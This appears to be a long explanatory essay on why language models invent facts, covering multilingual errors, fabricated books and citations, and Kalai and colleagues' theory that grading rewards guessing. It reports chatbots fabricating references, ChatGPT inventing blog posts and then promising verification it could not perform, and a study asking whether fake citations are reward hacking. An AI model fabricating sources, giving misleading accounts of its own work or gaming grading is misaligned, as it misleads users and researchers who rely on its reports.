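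These figures measure faithfulness, not how many facts a model knows. Part of the gap may also come from the method, because models tend to split words in smaller languages into more tokens, which gives the flagging program more chances to mark something as unsupported.

Other comparisons have produced conflicting results. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, had models from three families write biographies in 19 languages and checked them against Wikipedia. The rate of false statements varied, especially between languages with a lot of text online and those with little. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) covered 30 languages and six families of models, with questions that called for long answers. The models produced more false words in the larger languages, but only because they wrote more. The share of false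 words in an answer had no apparent relation to how much text a language has online. The differences in measures and questions may account for some of the disagreement.

Few tests of this kind cover Finnish well. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of tests for models in Finnish, includes a Finnish version of TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. A good score on it would not show that a model knows which party left the government talks in 2011. Other Finnish material serves different purposes. One collection of answers with the false words marked is meant for testing tools that detect such errors, and the broadcaster Yle has tested assistants that search the web.

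### Separating the language from the fact

To test whether a model invents answers because a fact is obscure or because the question is in Finnish, a researcher could ask it about famous and obscure facts in both Finnish and English. For example, the researcher could ask who won the 2024 presidential election and which party left Katainen's talks in June 2011. If the model answered the first question correctly and the second wrongly in both languages, obscurity would be the likelier cause. If it answered correctly in English but wrongly in Finnish, language would be the likelier cause. The researcher would need many such pairs and would have to ask each question several times.

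Chatbots might not always answer better in English. A question in Finnish shares more words with Finnish newspaper reports of government talks, so a model might recall a detail from them more easily in Finnish. It might do better in English on subjects that people mostly discuss in English, such as climate obstruction. Translating a question into English first is therefore not a dependable remedy.

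For Finnish political history, obscurity is probably a greater problem than language. Finnish has a large Wikipedia, and the gap between Danish and English was much smaller in the larger models that Thoresen and Smart tested. This evidence is indirect, and language can still matter when a question depends on a rare word or when, as in the Vaasa experiment, a candidate's position is translated and summarized before it reaches the model.

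## Books and co-authors that do not exist

Chatbots also invent books, although it is usually much easier to check whether a novelist wrote a certain book than to find out what happened in government talks, which even the participants may disagree about. In May 2025, two large American newspapers recommended ten books that chatbots had invented.

### The summer reading list

The list of 15 books appeared in a supplement called "Heat Index", which *The Philadelphia Inquirer* published on 15 May and the *Chicago Sun-Times* on 18 May. According to NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025), only five of the titles were real. The other ten were invented novels credited to well-known authors, including Isabel Allende and Percival Everett.

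Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, produced the list for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. He told NPR that AI had generated part of it. *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* (Bauder, 2025) reports that Buscaglia had not checked the results or told King Features about using AI, and that the company ended the working relationship. Willison (2025) quotes an interview in which the *Sun-Times*'s owner said that nobody there had reviewed the supplement, so apparently nobody searched for the titles before publication.

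The Allende novel, "Tidewater Dreams", was a good imitation of her work. Newser's *Books on This Reading List Are Impossible to Find* quotes the description, which promised a multigenerational saga set in a coastal town, with magical realism. Allende became famous with *The House of the Spirits*, a family saga of the same kind. The list also called the book her "first climate fiction novel", which helped explain why readers had never heard of her writing one. Readers who knew Allende's work would probably have found the entry more convincing than those who did not.

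Literary Hub's *Here are some real book recommendations based on those fake books* lists the five real books: *Bonjour Tristesse*, *Dandelion Wine*, *Atonement*, *Call Me by Your Name* and *Beautiful Ruins*. All are well known, and the newest came out in 2012, so each would appear many times in a model's training text. A list for the summer of 2025 also needs new books, and a model working without web search has little or no text about those. That may be why it got the old titles right and invented the others.

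### Blog posts that Murphy never wrote

The next month Richard Murphy, a British professor of accounting, described a similar experience on the blog Tax Research UK. He could not find an old post, so he asked ChatGPT to find it and list ten others on the same theme, with their web addresses. Some of the titles did not sound like his. He checked three of the posts and none existed, although ChatGPT had given exact titles and addresses that included publication dates. Murphy may well have picked the most suspicious ones, so the case does not show what share of the list was false.

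When Murphy asked about each of the invented posts, ChatGPT replied that it did not exist. Murphy also asked why it had listed them, and it replied that it had produced plausible titles and dates from the requested themes and Murphy's known positions. This explanation fits what is known about language models, but it is weak evidence of what happened in this case. The model generated it in the same way as the list, and an apology with a plausible reason is a likely reply to an accusation. One of the blog's readers made the same objection. Researchers have since tested more systematically whether questioning a model about its own references exposes the false ones.

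ChatGPT also promised to verify every reference from then on. Murphy expected this to work, but several readers doubted it. Such a promise does not change the model's weights, so it can affect later answers only if it remains in the text the model receives. Even then, a model without access to the blog could not keep the promise.

### Real parts in a false combination

References are easy to imitate because they follow rigid templates, as *GhostCite* (2026) points out. A book reference has an author, a title, a publisher and a year, and a journal reference also has a volume and page numbers. But who wrote a given work is often a rare fact, like the details of Finnish government talks.

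Suppose that a field has 50 papers, each by one of 20 authors, in one of 10 journals and from one of 10 years. These parts can be combined into 50 × 20 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 possible references, of which 50 are correct. A model does much better than a random draw because it has learned some of the connections between the parts. But the 99,950 false references also consist entirely of real parts, so a reader can't identify them by their form.

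In December 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, found that a manuscript submitted to a journal that Williamson edits cited a 2021 article called "Education governance and datafication" under Williamson's name. Williamson had never written it. An online search turned up the same title with another year, another journal and a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Pam, 2026) reproduces the opening of Williamson's account. The table breaks the co-authored citation into its parts, with details of the pair's real publications from *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025).

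| Element | In the reference | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| First author | B. Williamson | A real researcher in this field |
| Second author | N. Piattoeva | A real researcher who has written with Williamson |
| Year | 2022 | Close to their real joint work, from 2019 and 2020 |
| Title | Education Governance and Datafication | Three of Williamson's subjects in a row, but no such article |
| Journal | *Education and Information Technologies* | A real journal, but the two have not written for it together |
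| Volume | 27 | The right volume for 2022 |
| Pages | 3515–3531 | 17 pages, a normal length for an article |

Only the title is invented, and even that consists of words Williamson often uses. The 2021 version was arguably more convincing, because it named the *European Educational Research Journal*, where Williamson has published. Someone who copies a reference carelessly usually gets one or two details wrong. Here the journal, year, volume, pages and number of authors all differ between the two versions, which is easier to explain if a model filled in the template more than once.

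Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reports that an editorial credited two other researchers, both American, with articles they had not written. The editorial also attributed real articles to the wrong authors, much as one language model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper by other people.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100 false references from papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. The company GPTZero had found them in 53 of the 4,841 papers it scanned. One reference listed nine power engineers who had published a paper together in 2020, but gave that paper a false title, journal and page range. Ansari classified 27 references as mixtures of this kind and 66 as total inventions, with no overlap with any real work. Ansari's examples of total invention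 still name real journals and conferences, and one has the authors "John Smith and Jane Doe", both common names, so the count of 66 does not necessarily contradict the idea that the parts are usually real. Ansari also sorted the references alone.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched a database of researchers for the names credited in apparently invented references. These names were 22 per cent less likely to match anyone than the names in ordinary references. The researchers who did match had on average 69 per cent more publications than those credited in comparable real references. One would expect this of a program that favours probable names, since productive researchers' names appear more often in its training text.

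### How often models invent references

Early counts of invented references are now out of date. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked the two models then behind ChatGPT for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 18 per cent.

GPT-4o, from 2024, did about as well as GPT-4 in a later experiment on mental health. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, found that it had invented 35 of 176 references, or 20 per cent. The rate was 6 per cent for major depression, which has an enormous literature, but 28 per cent for binge eating disorder and 29 per cent for body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance. There were only 48 to 68 references for each condition, but the pattern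 matches the evidence on rare facts.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, made a much larger comparison. Ten models produced 69,557 references in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and a program searched for each one in three databases. Some of the results were:

| Model | References | Not confirmed as real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% |
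| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% |

Newer models were not always more accurate. GPT-5-mini was far more accurate than its predecessor, GPT-4o-mini, but Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5. GPT-5-mini also gave about half as many references as most of the others, so it may have avoided errors partly by listing only works it was more likely to get right.

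These rates are probably too high. Naser had another model look up 75 of the references that the program had classed as invented, and 8 turned out to be real. The rates also seem to count "probable" matches as invented, though 71 of the 75 probable matches that Naser had checked were genuine. Both errors inflate the rates, although Naser calls the figures conservative. The comparison between models is more reliable than the percentages. It is still weak evidence about the best chatbots of late 2026, because the OpenAI and Anthropic models were all small versions and none of the ten models had to search the web.

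All ten models did worse when Naser asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones. This is probably the effect of rarity again, since a new paper has had less time to appear in other people's reference lists. It would also fit the *Sun-Times* list, where the real books were mostly old. When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, the models gave none in 3,030 answers. Naser concludes that the request causes the fabrication. The request certainly creates the opportunity, but it does not explain why a model invents a reference instead of listing fewer.

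### False references in published papers

Researchers are supposed to check a chatbot's suggestions before they publish, which presumably removes most invented references. Two teams have tried to count, on a large scale, those that still get published.

Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles, and from three collections of preprints, which are papers made public before peer review. The team searched for every title in scholarly databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references fail such a search because of a typing error or an obscure source, so the team used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the increase above it. By August 2025 the increase had reached 0.27 per cent of references in PubMed Central and 1.91 per cent in SSRN, a preprint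 collection mainly in law and the social sciences. If the trend continued to December, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University looked for false references in PubMed Central. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers from 2023 had at least one false reference. For 2025 the share was one in 458, and during the first seven weeks of 2026 it reached one in 277. The team found 4,046 false references in 2,810 papers published since 2023.

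The two teams agree about the direction but differ widely on the size of the problem. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* gives Topaz's rate for the last quarter of 2025 as 51 invented references per 10,000 papers. The papers that Zhao and colleagues took from the same archive had about 51 references each, so their rate of 0.27 per cent of references comes to nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, or 27 times as many. One likely reason is that Topaz's team verified only references with an identifying number, which invented references may well lack. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references had one. Zhao and colleagues' method, however, would count real works as invented if researchers had begun to cite more sources that the databases do not cover. The true figure is probably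 somewhere between the two.

Smaller audits show that counts of invented references depend heavily on checking by hand. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined 5,514 references in survey papers about AI, and the software could not verify 17 per cent of them. But 78.5 per cent of these failures came from software misreading the file, and only 5.1 per cent, fewer than 50 references, were pure inventions. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) likewise found that most suspicious references were ordinary mistakes. The remaining 30 were in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent event.

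### Checking a title

The quickest way to check a reference is to enter its DOI, the permanent number that most journal articles now have, at doi.org, which should open the article's page. The reader then has to compare the title and authors with those in the reference, because an invented reference can include a real article's DOI. In the mental health experiment, GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the 35 references it invented, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.

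A reader can check a book's ISBN with simple arithmetic. If the digits of a valid 13-digit ISBN are multiplied alternately by 1 and 3, the results add up to a number divisible by 10. A random number passes this test one time in ten, so failure proves that the ISBN is wrong, but passing does not prove that the book exists. To confirm that, the reader must look up the number in a catalogue and see which book it belongs to. Many older books have no ISBN.

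Library catalogues can help readers check whether a book exists. WorldCat combines the holdings of thousands of libraries, and national libraries collect nearly everything that publishers in their country issue. If a supposed Finnish book from a commercial publisher is missing from the National Library of Finland's catalogue, it almost certainly does not exist. For a journal article without a DOI, readers can check the journal's table of contents to see what is printed on the cited pages. They can also ask the author, if living. Min Jin Lee, whom the *Sun-Times* list credited with "Nightshade Market", publicly denied having written it or planning to.

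Unpublished documents are harder to check. Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that the Library of Virginia believes ChatGPT generated about 15 per cent of the reference questions it receives by email. Some ask for letters or records that could exist only as a single copy, and no general catalogue lists all such documents. In *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (Roth, 2026), Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, says she cannot definitively prove that a reference is false. She can only say where a real article should be and that it is not there.

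### How an invented title spreads

Printing a false title gives people a reason to believe the book exists. In 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked To Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, librarian Eddie Kristan says several library users asked for the same invented books after the newspapers ran their list.

Google Scholar can help invented references spread. Tay explains that it extracts the references from each paper and tries to match them to documents. If it finds no match, it may create an entry from the reference alone, marked "[CITATION]". This is useful for real works that are not online, but it also makes invented articles appear in search results with a citation count. Other researchers see the entry and cite the article without reading it, which raises the count. The invented article attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva had reached 43 citations.

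Tay is not sure that a chatbot started this reference, because some of the papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. People invented and garbled references before then too. However, a 2019 paper could not have cited an article dated 2021 or 2022 unless an earlier version of the reference was already circulating, and Tay concedes that the dates on these poor-quality papers may be wrong.

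Web search does not reliably stop fabricated references from spreading. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the article, it replied that the article existed and offered a page that merely cited it as proof. The paid version, which reasoned for longer, sometimes found a social media post exposing the reference as fake, but its answers varied with the wording of the question.

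Chatbots may also repeat false references from their training text. Ansari found one of the invented NeurIPS references in an early version of another team's paper and inferred that a model had learned it there. Tay thinks this is generally unlikely, because any one false reference is a tiny part of the training text. Ansari's example doesn't settle the question, because the NeurIPS authors could have copied the reference or a chatbot could have found it by searching the web.

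Corrections are rare. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and estimated that 85 per cent of the invented references were still there. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 per cent of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

Some research tools avoid the problem by not letting the model write references. In the design that Tay describes, a program retrieves passages from a database of real papers and labels each with a code. The model cites passages only by code. A second program checks that each code belongs to a retrieved passage and replaces it with the author, title and year from the database. An invented code fails the check, so the references cannot include an invented book or article, though the model can still cite a real work for a claim that the work does not contain.

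## A researcher's birthday and thesis title: the statistical explanation

Language models get rare facts wrong more often than common ones, whether the question is about a Finnish cabinet or an article on a psychiatric disorder. Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and three colleagues have tried to explain this mathematically, and also to explain why chatbots guess when they could say "I don't know". Their opening examples are about Kalai.

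In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral thesis:

| | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
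| DeepSeek (R1) | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |
| The real thesis | Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

The invented titles would all suit a machine learning theorist, and ChatGPT named the right university, so the models had probably learned something about Kalai's career. Knowing his career doesn't help predict his birthday, so birthdays are simpler to analyse.

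### Generating and recognising true statements

If a model generated only true statements, the probabilities it assigned to statements could also be used to tell true ones from false ones. Kalai and colleagues infer from this that when true and false statements of some kind are hard to tell apart, a model trained to imitate the true ones will sometimes generate false ones.

Their proof considers only plausible texts and divides them into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. They then imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts, as common as they are in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every text a probability. A text counts as "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an "error" if it is not. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large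 language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper in *Nature*, prove that

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is false;
- m is the share of the test that the model gets wrong;
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and errors;
- δ is a measure of poor calibration: the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it counts as valid and the total probability of those same texts in the training distribution.

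In an imaginary example, every text states the birthday of one of 100 people, each equally likely to come up. There are 100 valid texts and 36,400 errors (364 wrong dates for each person). The model has learned 80 of the birthdays and has never seen the other 20. If it is well calibrated, it gives each birthday it knows a probability of 1 in 100. It spreads the remaining 20 per cent evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about the other 20 people, giving each a probability of 1 in 36,500.

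The threshold is 1 in 36,400, so the model accepts the 80 known birthdays and rejects everything else. Its only mistakes are the 20 true birthdays it rejects. Valid texts make up half the test, so these mistakes are 10 per cent of it, and m is 0.10. The model and the training distribution both assign the 80 known birthdays a total probability of 80 per cent, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 0.20 − 100/36,400, or 19.7 per cent. The actual rate is 19.9 per cent, because a fifth of the model's outputs are about an unknown birthday, and only 1 in 365 of those is right.

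The general proof treats the two mistakes on the test separately. When the model accepts an error, it has given that text a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the text's weight in the test. When it rejects valid texts, calibration means it still gives the texts below the threshold roughly the right total probability. The valid texts among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest goes to errors.

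Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling down all their probabilities would reduce its prediction error, and training normally makes such adjustments. The proof also assumes error-free training text, and Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to raise the model's error rate.

### Facts that appear once

Researchers can estimate how many birthdays are missing from a model's training data from the number that appear in it only once. The idea comes from Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper on the frequencies of species. Suppose a collector has caught 100 butterflies, 20 of which are the only one of their species in the collection. To estimate the chance that the next catch will be a new species, the collector can take out each butterfly in turn and check whether the other 99 include its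 species. In 20 of the 100 checks, they don't, so the estimate is 20 per cent.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to training text. Their singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. If a text mentions birthdays 100 times, with one mention each for 20 obscure people and eight each for ten famous ones, the singleton rate is 20 per cent. So about 20 per cent of further birthday questions from the same source should concern someone whose birthday is not in the text. A calibrated base model gets nearly all of these wrong, so its error rate on all the questions should be at least about 20 per cent.

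The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. In this example, 20 of the 30 people appear only once, but the rate is 20 per cent because there are 100 mentions in total. The model won't necessarily get those 20 birthdays wrong, and it may have memorised all of them. They are used only to estimate how much is missing from the training data.

The exact theorem subtracts some further terms. With at least 99 per cent probability,

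err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, ln is the natural logarithm, and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question c (the smallest such number, if questions differ), which is 364 for birthdays. With only 100 examples, the term containing N is larger than 6, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If sr is 0.20 and δ is zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7 per cent with a million examples and at least 18 per cent with 100 million. The rule of thumb therefore suits very large collections, which developers use. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much higher.

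The theorem assumes that every possible answer to a question is equally likely to be right, and that knowing the answer to one question doesn't help with another. It also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training text. The theorem covers training text that includes "I don't know" replies, so adding them does not remove the problem. Birthdays fit these assumptions well, but thesis titles do not, because a person's field makes some titles far more likely than others.

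In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a similar bound for a model that writes without being asked a question and never abstains. They called facts that appear once "monofacts". One of their examples is posts about who ate what, where and when. If half of such posts appear only once, a calibrated model that writes new ones should be wrong about half the time.

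### Why invented books need another explanation

The singleton rate does not explain invented books and articles very well, although they are among the best-known fabrications. Kalai and Vempala point out that authors want readers to find their work. Even an uncited article usually appears on its author's web page and CV and in several indexes. Few references should therefore be singletons, so the theory gives no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Kalai's thesis probably also appears in several places, so the two opening examples may have different causes.

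Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores references such as titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. They prove a second lower bound on the error rate for cases like this, where no model of a given design can do the task well. Their example is an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It cannot predict whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "She" or "He" it depends on is too far back. If both are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

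A better design can remove such errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one, but reasoning would not produce an unpublished birthday.

Poor storage may cause errors well beyond references. In the experiment by Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, small models trained on Wikipedia got wrong most facts mentioned in fewer than 1,024 sentences. Many of those facts must have appeared dozens of times, so the singleton rate, which counts only facts that appear once, would leave them out. The rate is best read as a minimum for one source of error.

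The singleton rate for a real chatbot is also hard to estimate, and Kalai and colleagues do not measure it on web-scale text. Kalai and Vempala note that developers remove duplicate documents before training, so some repeated facts presumably end up appearing only once. They add that in many kinds of data the share of items that appear once stays constant as the collection grows, so more text may not lower the rate.

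### An experiment with film facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models small enough to control fully. They took facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained simple models to predict each item from the one before, and varied how many of the facts appeared only once. They trained each model on 10,000 statements and had it generate 10,000 of its own.

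As the share of monofacts rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. This supports the link between rarity and error, but the increase is only half as steep as the rule of thumb suggests, so a model with 20 per cent monofacts would make false statements about 10 per cent of the time. The theorem still holds because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which also increased with the share of monofacts.

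Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the calibration worse. They repeated a small part of the training data several times, which made the models overconfident about those facts and less likely to produce uncertain ones. In T5-Small, a small neural network that they trained on invented biographies, repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40 per cent. Its accuracy when asked for particular facts stayed roughly the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slightly.

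That figure probably does not carry over to chatbots. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, repetition late in training made false statements more common. Repetition at the start reduced them by 8 to 10 per cent. All these models are tiny by current standards. Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the paper for the journal that published it. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may start bringing up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

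### From base models to chatbots

The theorems apply to any language model, but they are informative only when δ is small. If the singleton rate and δ are both 0.20, for example, the lower bound on the error rate is zero. Post-training can make δ large, as OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 suggest. DeepSeek-V3 had already been through post-training when it guessed Kalai's birthday, so the pretraining argument alone can't explain why it gave three dates instead of answering "I don't know".

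Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are usually graded, with a wrong answer scoring no lower than "I don't know". They compare models to students in an exam, who score better on average by guessing than by leaving a question blank, as long as the guess has some chance of being right. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

They examined ten influential tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses other models to grade answers on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for an answer that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than an honest refusal.

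Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but if a point were deducted for each wrong answer, it would score −56 per cent and GPT-5-mini −5 per cent. When the researchers told both models to guess whenever they were unsure, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8 per cent against 20.2 per cent. Its lower accuracy on the ordinary test therefore came from declining to guess.

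### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. For a model whose answer has probability c of being right, the average score from answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if the expected score is above zero. Multiplying this inequality by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, or c − ct > t − ct, which simplifies to c > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence, c, is above the threshold, t.

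| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 version of the paper misprints the cost for t = 0.75 as 2, and the *Nature* version corrects it to 3.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in some Indian entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state its penalty, a practice they call an open rubric, because a model can't otherwise adjust its caution to match. They also say developers should put penalties into the tests they already compete on, since a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore.

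To see how grading affects the choice of methods, the researchers tested a simple check on four models. The model answers a question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results on SimpleQA under ordinary instructions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the paper's rounded scores.

| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
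|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. With a stated penalty of one point, the check raised every score.

It also raised every score when the stated penalty was zero, but that result is less meaningful because the researchers changed the check in that case. The model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so they were in effect comparing two different methods.

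Telling the models about the penalty was not enough either. A stated penalty of one point improved their scores somewhat, even without the check. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. They presumably need training to judge when not to answer.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. A model might learn to be careful only when a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing in ordinary conversation. The scoring rule also sorts every reply into right, wrong or abstaining, so it has no suitable category for "I would guess 2001, but I'm not sure".

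### Whether grading is the main cause

It seems clear that most tests reward guessing, but less clear how much this shapes the models. Public tests are separate from the reward that adjusts a model's weights in post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use test scores to choose data, designs and training methods. This is plausible, but the researchers do not measure the effect. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper, and a company that designs its own training rewards can change them without waiting for public tests to change.

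The most direct test so far had mixed results. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared the same open models before and after post-training, using 900 questions on law, science and medicine. Some questions asked for well-known works, some for obscure ones, and some for works that do not exist. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8 per cent in the base models to 56.7 per cent after post-training.

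This does not necessarily contradict the claim that fabrication begins in pretraining. Base models often fail to answer a question at all, so a low rate of false citations does not show that they are better at recognising what they don't know. Asking explicitly for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base ones. Naboulsi also trained a program to score answers by how their citations looked, without checking that the works existed. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86 per cent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

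These results would fit a reward for answers that look well supported. However, before collecting any data, Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and this pattern did not appear. The final analysis had an 83 per cent chance of detecting the predicted effect if it existed. A simpler explanation is that post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, so it supplies citations when a user requests them. Naboulsi concludes that the reward is a possible cause but not a proven one, and that proof would require changing the reward during training. Other reasons for caution are that the largest model had 72 billion weights and that only one person checked the labels used to validate the automatic judge.

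*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) assigns grading a smaller role. It attributes a baseline of errors to basic limits and imperfect data, and describes the reward for guessing as amplifying them. Kalai and colleagues also trace the first errors to pretraining, so the two positions differ mostly on how much error would remain if the grading changed.

### Whether fabrication is inevitable

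Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the view that language models will always hallucinate, though their paper's title seems to support it and some researchers and journalists have argued for it. In OpenAI's summary of the later work, Kalai and colleagues likewise deny that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. They describe a system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This system would never fabricate an answer, and although by their own theorem it would be a badly calibrated model of language, that would matter to few users.

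*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) points out that a system that abstains on every question never hallucinates. Most users would mind a system that could answer so little, so it is more useful to ask how many questions a system can answer while guaranteeing that it makes no false statements. The claim that hallucination is inevitable is much stronger for a system that must answer everything than for one that may decline, and people who disagree about it are often talking about different systems.

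Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. They prove that a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, because true statements are rare among plausible ones. If someone's birthday is absent from the training data and the model produces a date anyway, the date will be wrong 364 times in 365. Poor calibration reduces hallucination only if it also lowers the innovation rate, as the repeated examples in Miao and Kearns's experiment apparently did.

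One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds, under its basic assumptions, weakens as the training text grows, which left open the possibility that enough text would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava's new bounds do not weaken in this way, so more text alone will not eliminate hallucination as long as a model keeps producing new statements.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies the same trade-off in an algorithm that sees valid strings from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. For some collections of languages, the task is possible only if the algorithm may keep making errors at a certain rate. For others, no error rate makes it possible. These results are about abstract languages, so they give no figure for a chatbot, but they suggest that a system may have to make some errors to say anything new.

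Das and Srivastava's result depends on the assumption that, given a model's training text, every statement not in that text is equally likely to be true. This is nearly right for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can work out a sum that was not in its training text. It is also wrong for some questions about politics. For example, a model that has learned that Rinne led the government talks in 2019 can infer that Orpo did not.

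## A paper credited to the wrong author: what happens inside the model

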